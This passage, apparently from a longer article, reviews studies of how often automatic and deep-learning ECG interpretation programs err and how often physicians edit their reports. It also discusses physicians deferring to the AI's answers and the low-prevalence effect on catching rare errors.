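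The Polish comparison of 2025, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, put the error rate at about 39%, roughly three times Shah and Rubin's 12% from 18 years earlier. Most of the difference comes from a broader definition of error, since the Polish team counted errors of every kind, including those about conduction, blood supply and the size of the heart's chambers. The device reported a false rhythm disturbance on 41 tracings and missed a real one on 33. Depending on how many tracings had both, it made rhythm errors on between 8% and 14% of the ECGs, a range that includes Shah and Rubin's figure.

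The choice of patients matters as much. Computers read sinus rhythm far more reliably than other rhythms (95.0% against 53.5% correct in Shah and Rubin's sample). A program with this accuracy would misread the rhythm on about 7% of ECGs at a clinic where 5% of patients have a rhythm other than sinus, and on about 22% on a cardiac ward where 40% do. Grauer and colleagues noted that the same panel of experts could reach "dramatically different conclusions" about the same program in different clinical settings. They also expected physicians to report fewer errors when asked whether they agree with the computer than when they write their own interpretations first.

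Even a recent program can do badly on an unusual group of patients. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* tested AI on the ECGs of 681 people with a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Atrial fibrillation was present in 24.8% of them, but the AI reported it in 4.3%. It gave no abnormal diagnosis for 82.2%, although 74% had inverted T waves. A hospital that sees few such patients would hardly notice these errors.

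Japanese specialists think that programs have improved. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes accuracy as having risen gradually over half a century but still being unsatisfactory to expert readers. This is an informed judgment, because the task force collected misread ECGs that its members had come across in practice and did not measure the improvement. Researchers could measure it directly by running an old and a new version of one program on the same stored tracings and having the same experts judge both sets of results without knowing which version produced them.

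### When deep learning writes the draft

The 12SL versions at Cedars-Sinai apply mostly hand-written rules. Newer programs use deep learning, in which a neural network is trained on millions of past ECGs, and may change how much editing physicians have to do. In the Mayo Clinic test by Kashou and colleagues, three specialists graded unlabelled reports on 500 ECGs, including reports from a deep-learning program.

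| Who wrote the report | Ideal | Minor edits needed | Major edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12SL program | 63.9% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| Deep-learning program | 70.5% | 21.3% | 8.2% |
| Cardiologist, starting from the 12SL text | 74.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

The deep-learning program's reports needed about 40% fewer major edits than the 12SL program's, but almost as many minor ones. Physicians who made every edit the specialists wanted would have changed about 36% of the 12SL reports and 30% of the deep-learning reports. Some of this difference may be a matter of style, because the deep-learning program was trained on reports signed at the same clinic and would have picked up the clinic's usual phrases. Physicians at another hospital might have to reword more of its reports.

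A drop of six or seven points is much smaller than the 26-point fall at Cedars-Sinai between 2015–16 and 2019–20, when the hospital mostly kept the same version of a conventional program. If a new type of software reduces the need for edits by only that much, small updates to the old type are less likely to have caused most of the decline.

The 2023 revision rate looks low compared with the bottom row. The Mayo specialists would have changed about a quarter of the reports that other cardiologists had already corrected and signed, whereas physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed only 18.4% of the computer's reports. Part of the difference may be that marking a report as needing a minor edit takes less effort than typing the edit during a working day.

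Radiologists are similarly critical of one another. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which readers accepted 70.5% of chest X-ray reports written by AI and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. A physician who changed everything that seemed imperfect would therefore still edit many drafts that were as good as a colleague's. If the revision rate fell close to zero, it would probably be because physicians had become more tolerant and the program had become more accurate.

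Chiu and colleagues cite the Mayo test as a real-world implementation, but in that test Kashou and colleagues graded stored reports and didn't observe physicians editing the AI's drafts at work. Hospital deployments have so far produced little evidence about edits. For instance, Accorsi and colleagues reported how quickly the cardiologists in São Paulo responded and what they diagnosed, but not how often they departed from the AI's analysis.

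AI might change the type of edits physicians make. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared an AI program with certified technicians on 14,606 longer recordings, from monitors that patients wore for two weeks on average. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the findings. The AI detected 98.6% of critical rhythm disturbances and the technicians 80.3%, but the AI also raised more than twice as many false alarms (12 against 5 per 1,000 days of recording). Physicians who received the AI's drafts directly would have few findings to add and more to delete, and deleting is probably easier.

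Physicians can check a report carefully and still change little of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small pilot study outside cardiology, three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 patients and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but didn't report saving significant time, because they were still responsible for every statement and had to verify it. However, the researchers asked about time savings instead of timing the work, and physicians may check more thoroughly in a pilot study than they would after a year of accurate drafts.

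A persuasive program can also lead physicians to give up correct readings. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, six physicians made 2,418 decisions about whether an ECG showed heart muscle disease, first alone and then with the AI's answer. All six did better overall with the AI. They corrected 317 wrong decisions but also changed 100 right ones to wrong, nearly a quarter of all changes between right and wrong. If the AI writes the draft report, a physician who defers to it in this way would sign the draft unchanged, and the revision rate would fall.

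### When errors become rare

By making errors rarer, better software can cause physicians to miss a larger share of those that remain. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The paper also cites studies in which readers detected a smaller share of wrist fractures and blood clots in the lungs when these were less common.

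Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more of the planted cancers in daily work than in the laboratory. They think rarity mainly makes people want more evidence before they report a finding. Searchers become less willing to call a doubtful case abnormal and quicker to stop looking. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in daily work (20% against 27% in the laboratory), although that difference could be due to chance.

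Physicians may also change fewer reports out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that when people searching for a target almost always give the same response, they sometimes give it automatically, even when a target is there. A physician who has signed 40 correct reports in a row might likewise sign the next one before noticing its error.

Suppose that physicians miss wrong ECG reports at the same rates as people missed targets in Wolfe's experiment. If a program gets 10% of reports wrong, 1,000 of every 10,000 reports are wrong, and physicians sign 160 of those without correcting them. If a program gets 1% wrong, 100 are wrong, and physicians sign 30 uncorrected. Patients are much safer with the second program, even though the physicians' catch rate drops from 84% to 70%. The share of all reports that physicians correct falls from 8.4% to 0.7%, mostly because the software is better and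 only slightly because the catch rate is lower.

Over-reading differs from these searches, so the real figures could be quite different. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms looks for signs of one disease, whereas a confirming physician checks several statements and may find something to change in every third or fourth report. Some errors are rare, though, such as the computer calling an ECG normal when it shows a heart attack, and physicians who regularly correct pacemaker statements may still have little practice at catching those.

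The effect also can't easily explain the fall in version 22's revision rate, because it depends on errors becoming less common and the program had the same version number throughout. It is more relevant to future reading, as hospitals adopt more accurate programs. Evans and colleagues mention that laboratory researchers can influence the effect by showing people a burst of images with many targets before a search in which targets are rare. An ECG department could try this by starting a session with a short set of reports containing known errors, then measuring whether physicians catch more of the real errors in the worklist that follows.
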